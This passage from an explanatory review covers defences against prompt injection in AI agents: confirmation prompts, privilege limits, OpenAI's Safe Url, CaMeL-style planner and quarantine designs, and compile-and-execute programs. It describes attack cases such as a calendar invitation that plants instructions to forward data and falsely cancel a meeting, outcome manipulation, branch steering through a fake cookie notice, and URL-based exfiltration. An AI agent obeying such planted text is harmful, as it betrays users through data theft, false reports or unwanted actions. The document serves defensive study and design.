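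The reason for a tool call is harder to establish than its contents, because the explanation often comes from the model that the attacker has misled, as in the forged GitHub comment attack. Ordinary software can avoid relying on the model's account by taking the recipient and full text directly from the tool call, but it can't explain what prompted the call.

Piet and colleagues also warn that users who must review many actions get into the habit of approving them. An attacker can therefore still succeed if the action looks like part of the job, or if it is triggered when the user has stopped reading the prompts.

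### Taking away a tool or a way out

Developers can also assume that the model will sometimes obey an attacker, and limit the damage. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The worker's employer expects some customers to lie, so its software caps the refunds.

David C prefers such limits, provided that ordinary software enforces them, to trying to keep malicious text away from the model. He cites a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the assistant in the email example couldn't search the mailbox after reading the stranger's invoice, because the stranger couldn't search it either. The rule would stop the theft, but it would also prevent the assistant from answering a stranger's question with information from the user's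 other emails.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes Safe Url, which guards against one way of stealing data, hiding it in a web address that the agent opens. Safe Url is designed to detect when an address would pass on information from the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks the visit and tells the agent to find another way.

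According to an OpenAI help page, ChatGPT decides whether to ask for confirmation of a link in its answers based partly on what OpenAI has learned by scanning websites for its search results. If a site has opted out of being indexed by OpenAI, ChatGPT asks for confirmation of every link to it. The confirmation prompt is more useful than most because it shows the data that would be sent.

Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* points out two weaknesses in Safe Url. An attacker may still be able to leak small amounts of data through the pattern of pages the agent visits, and some OpenAI developers may not know about the safeguard and so leave it out of new features. Safe Url also doesn't stop an attacker from making the agent delete files, buy something or give the user a false answer.

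Atlas also has a broader limit, a "logged out mode" in which the agent browses without access to the user's accounts (Fortune, 2025). An agent in this mode couldn't have opened Gmail for the attacker who posted on Reddit, but it also can't do anything for the user that requires logging in.

### Choosing the actions before reading the text

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend less flexible agents, restricted so that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any harmful action. They describe six design patterns that apply this restriction to different degrees.

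| Pattern | How it works | What a stranger's text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing the model does |
| Plan then execute | The model lists its tool calls before reading any results | What the calls contain |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns, say, yes or no | The answer for that document |
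| Dual LLM | One model has tools but never reads outside text; another reads it but has no tools | Values that the first model passes on without seeing them |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program, which then runs on the outside text | Values in the program, and which of its branches runs |
| Context minimization | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | The answer, if the text is in the retrieved results |

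The last pattern mainly protects against malicious text in the prompt itself, for example text that a user has copied from a website.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines the dual-LLM and code-then-execute patterns. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes an extension, describes CaMeL's parts. A planner, called the privileged LLM, receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A second model, the quarantined LLM, extracts information from untrusted text and has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, makes the tool calls and stores the results. It tags each value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks these tags against a policy before each tool call.

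In the notation used earlier, the planner sees only the user's task τ, and none of the observations, when it writes a program π:

π = Planner(τ)

aₖ = fₖ(vₖ)

At step k, the program calls the tool fₖ with the value vₖ. The observations can change vₖ and determine which of the program's existing branches runs. But an attacker can't add a call, because the planner has already written every call the program can make.

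### A schedule for the boss

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a user who asks her assistant to send today's schedule to her boss, John Doe. Suppose an attacker has sent her an invitation whose description contains instructions for the assistant to forward her calendar to an outside address and list her boss's three o'clock meeting as cancelled.

1. The planner reads the request and writes a program with three steps: read today's calendar, have the quarantined model format it, and email the result to John Doe's address.
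2. The interpreter reads the calendar and stores the events, including the attacker's invitation. The planner never sees them.
3. The quarantined model reads the events. It may want to obey both instructions, but it has no tool for sending email, so the first one has no effect. It can obey the second by writing that the meeting is cancelled.
4. The interpreter checks the policy and sends the schedule to John Doe, as the program specifies.

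The attacker couldn't redirect the email or make the agent send a new one, but he could change its contents. If the boss believes the schedule and misses the meeting, the attack has succeeded even though the agent made only planned tool calls. Fixing the plan in advance doesn't prevent this kind of attack, called outcome manipulation.

The tags help in some cases. If the user had asked the assistant to send a report to an address mentioned in an email, the quarantined model would have to extract that address. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which formally models such agents, gives a similar example in which the extracted address keeps its "untrusted" tag, so a policy can block anything sent to it.

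The same approach works less well for the schedule. A policy could block the assistant from sending any text that an outsider has influenced, but then it could never send a schedule that included an outsider's invitation. Policies therefore need exceptions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, calls one kind "endorsement", which lets less trusted data influence a protected decision. It also describes Prudentia, a planner that distinguishes permission to trust data from approval to perform an action.

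Tags can also miss leaks. Suppose a program checks a private file and sends one of two standard emails depending on what it finds. Neither email contains text from the file, but the recipient can work out what the program found. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives machine-checked proofs for a small agent with CaMeL-style tags. In its example, the tags stop every attempt to send data, however the quarantined model behaves. But tags that track only data, and not the program's choices, can't prevent leaks in every plan. CaMeL's strict mode is designed to track those choices too, though the proofs don't cover it. An attacker who can see the contents of refused tool calls may also learn something from them.

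### What the separation costs

In Choi and colleagues' test, the strict version of CaMeL more than halved the share of ordinary tasks completed. Computer-use agents are even harder to protect this way, because they normally look at the screen after every click to decide what to do next.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a program with branches for what might appear on the screen. At each step, a quarantined model describes the screen, another call compares the description with what the planner predicted, and the interpreter picks the matching branch. These programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo.

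The researchers tested the system on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 109 tasks, apparently the ones it had solved without the separation. With the separation, it solved 28.4 per cent of them on the first try and 56.9 per cent in at least one of five tries. The paper's headline figure of 57 per cent is the five-try result, which assumes that something can pick out the successful attempt. If an agent sends messages or deletes files, repeated tries may also do more damage than a single one. The system used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent.

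The separation did not reduce every model's performance. UI-TARS, a small open model, completed 24.4 per cent of all tasks without it and 29.0 per cent with it, although the model was allowed three tries for the second figure. Foerster and colleagues found that success depended mostly on the planner, so a weak agent can benefit from a stronger model's plan.

Their system was also vulnerable to what they call branch steering. Many programs contain a routine for closing cookie notices. The researchers put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, and the quarantined model gave the fake notice's location. The program then clicked on it, which took the agent to the attacker's site without departing from the plan. They had left out CaMeL's policies because a click has no fixed meaning for a policy to check. Neither comparing the screen with the page's source nor asking a second model stopped all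 such attacks.

### Programs for websites

Piet and colleagues want to replace clicks with named functions, such as ones for searching a shop's catalogue or adding a product to the basket. In their design, which they call "compile-and-execute", the agent would write a program using these functions before it reads any page.

Six annotators went through the 860 tasks in WebArena and judged that a fixed program could complete 81 per cent of them without any language model at run time. The other 19 per cent would need a quarantined model, for example to decide whether a review is negative, but none would need a new plan halfway through.

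No agent ran these tasks. The annotators assumed every site offered a complete set of functions, but the real interface of WebArena's discussion forum supports only 33 per cent of the forum's 129 tasks. A fixed program also handles unexpected situations badly. If the user misspells "furniture", the program may search for the misspelled word, find nothing and stop, whereas an ordinary agent would notice the mistake and try again.

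Developers could write the missing functions themselves, but this gives attackers another opening if a language model writes them after inspecting live pages. A stranger's comment on one of those pages could get the model to include malicious code in a function. Every later program that used the function would then run that code, even though its planner had never seen the comment. Piet and colleagues therefore want people or strict automatic checks to approve the functions before programs use them.

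Outcome manipulation is also possible here. If the program asks a quarantined model whether a proposed code change is valid, and approves the change on a "yes", the attacker needs only a false "yes" to get malicious code into the project. Whether the fixed plan limits the harm depends on what the user asked for, since a false answer in a summary of reviews may only lead to a bad purchase.

### Will there ever be a complete solution?

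David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on 8 December 2025 that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be, because language models don't separate data from instructions. He warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and adds that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

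Two weeks later OpenAI published *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). According to eWeek, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, much like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". This argument differs from David C's. A model that separated data from instructions perfectly might still be deceived, just as fraudsters deceive people who can tell an email from an employer's order. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reported that outside experts called the risks "a feature not a bug" and also doubted a full solution.

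Optimism about defences rests on newer models, mainly on the zero attack success rate for Opus 5 in the browser. The Decoder presented that result as a possible solution. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) argues that preventing the attack is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A commenter objected that the paper it cites for the impossibility claim is about jailbreaks, and that a different kind of model might not have the problem.

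Neither side has evidence that settles the question. The results for Opus 5 show that finding a working attack on a well-defended browser agent has become much harder, but they can't rule one out. Anthropic wrote of the earlier Opus 4.5 that a 1 per cent attack success rate was still a meaningful risk.

The sceptics have good evidence that particular defences fail, but Nasr and colleagues tested defences from 2025 or earlier, and breaking those 12 doesn't prove that others will fail. David C's argument applies to how current models work, and he says only that a full solution may never come. The Schneier on Security post states the impossibility of a full solution more firmly than this evidence allows.

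Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a solution. A company that fears mass fraud may be satisfied if attacks become too expensive to be worthwhile. A bank whose agent can transfer any amount needs to know the worst possible outcome, which it can't learn from a low attack success rate in tests. Fixing the agent's plan in advance can partly answer that question, because it rules out unplanned actions as long as the planner, the interpreter and the tools are sound. It doesn't guarantee that the planned transfer has the right account number.

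### Fitting the defence to the agent

Email and calendar assistants are the best candidates for a fixed plan. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it very unlikely that the choice and order of an assistant's actions should depend on what strangers write. Even a request to tell regular collaborators about a holiday fits a fixed plan, although the program has to work out who they are and send a variable number of emails. The main exception is a request like "read my emails and complete all the action items", which Piet and colleagues give as an example of a task that can't have a fixed plan. Sending an email is also a single, visible act, so a confirmation prompt that shows the real recipient and text is practical. Neither a fixed plan nor a confirmation prompt protects the user from a false summary.

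Coding agents have to let what they read influence what they do next. An agent fixing a bug runs the program, reads the error message and decides what to try, so nobody can write its plan in advance. The safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider shows the agent only a strictly formatted description of outside code, with method names limited to, say, 30 characters. The agent then loses the explanations and examples that programmers rely on.

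Asking the user to confirm each action doesn't suit coding agents either, because they run so many commands and can add malicious code or a malicious package that the developer runs later. It makes more sense to limit the damage by running them on a machine with little network access and no valuable credentials, such as the saved token in the GitInject tests. Someone still has to read the code before it is used, since a sandbox doesn't make it safe to run elsewhere.

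Browser agents could follow fixed plans on sites that offer a good set of functions, but most sites don't offer one yet. Piet and colleagues accept that ordinary agents will remain better for sites that change often, for open-ended exploration and for tasks across many sites. When a fixed plan fails, they suggest that the agent stop with an error message, or that the planner write a new plan from a standard error code without seeing the page. They also suggest switching, if the user agrees, to an ordinary agent that has read-only access or needs confirmation for each change.

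Until more sites offer such functions, the most useful way to limit a browser agent is probably to restrict which of the user's accounts it can access. An agent can compare hotels in Lisbon without access to any accounts, and the user can log in to the booking site once she has chosen one. This keeps her email and bank accounts out of reach during the part of the task when the agent reads the most text written by strangers, though a hostile review can still steer her to a worse hotel.
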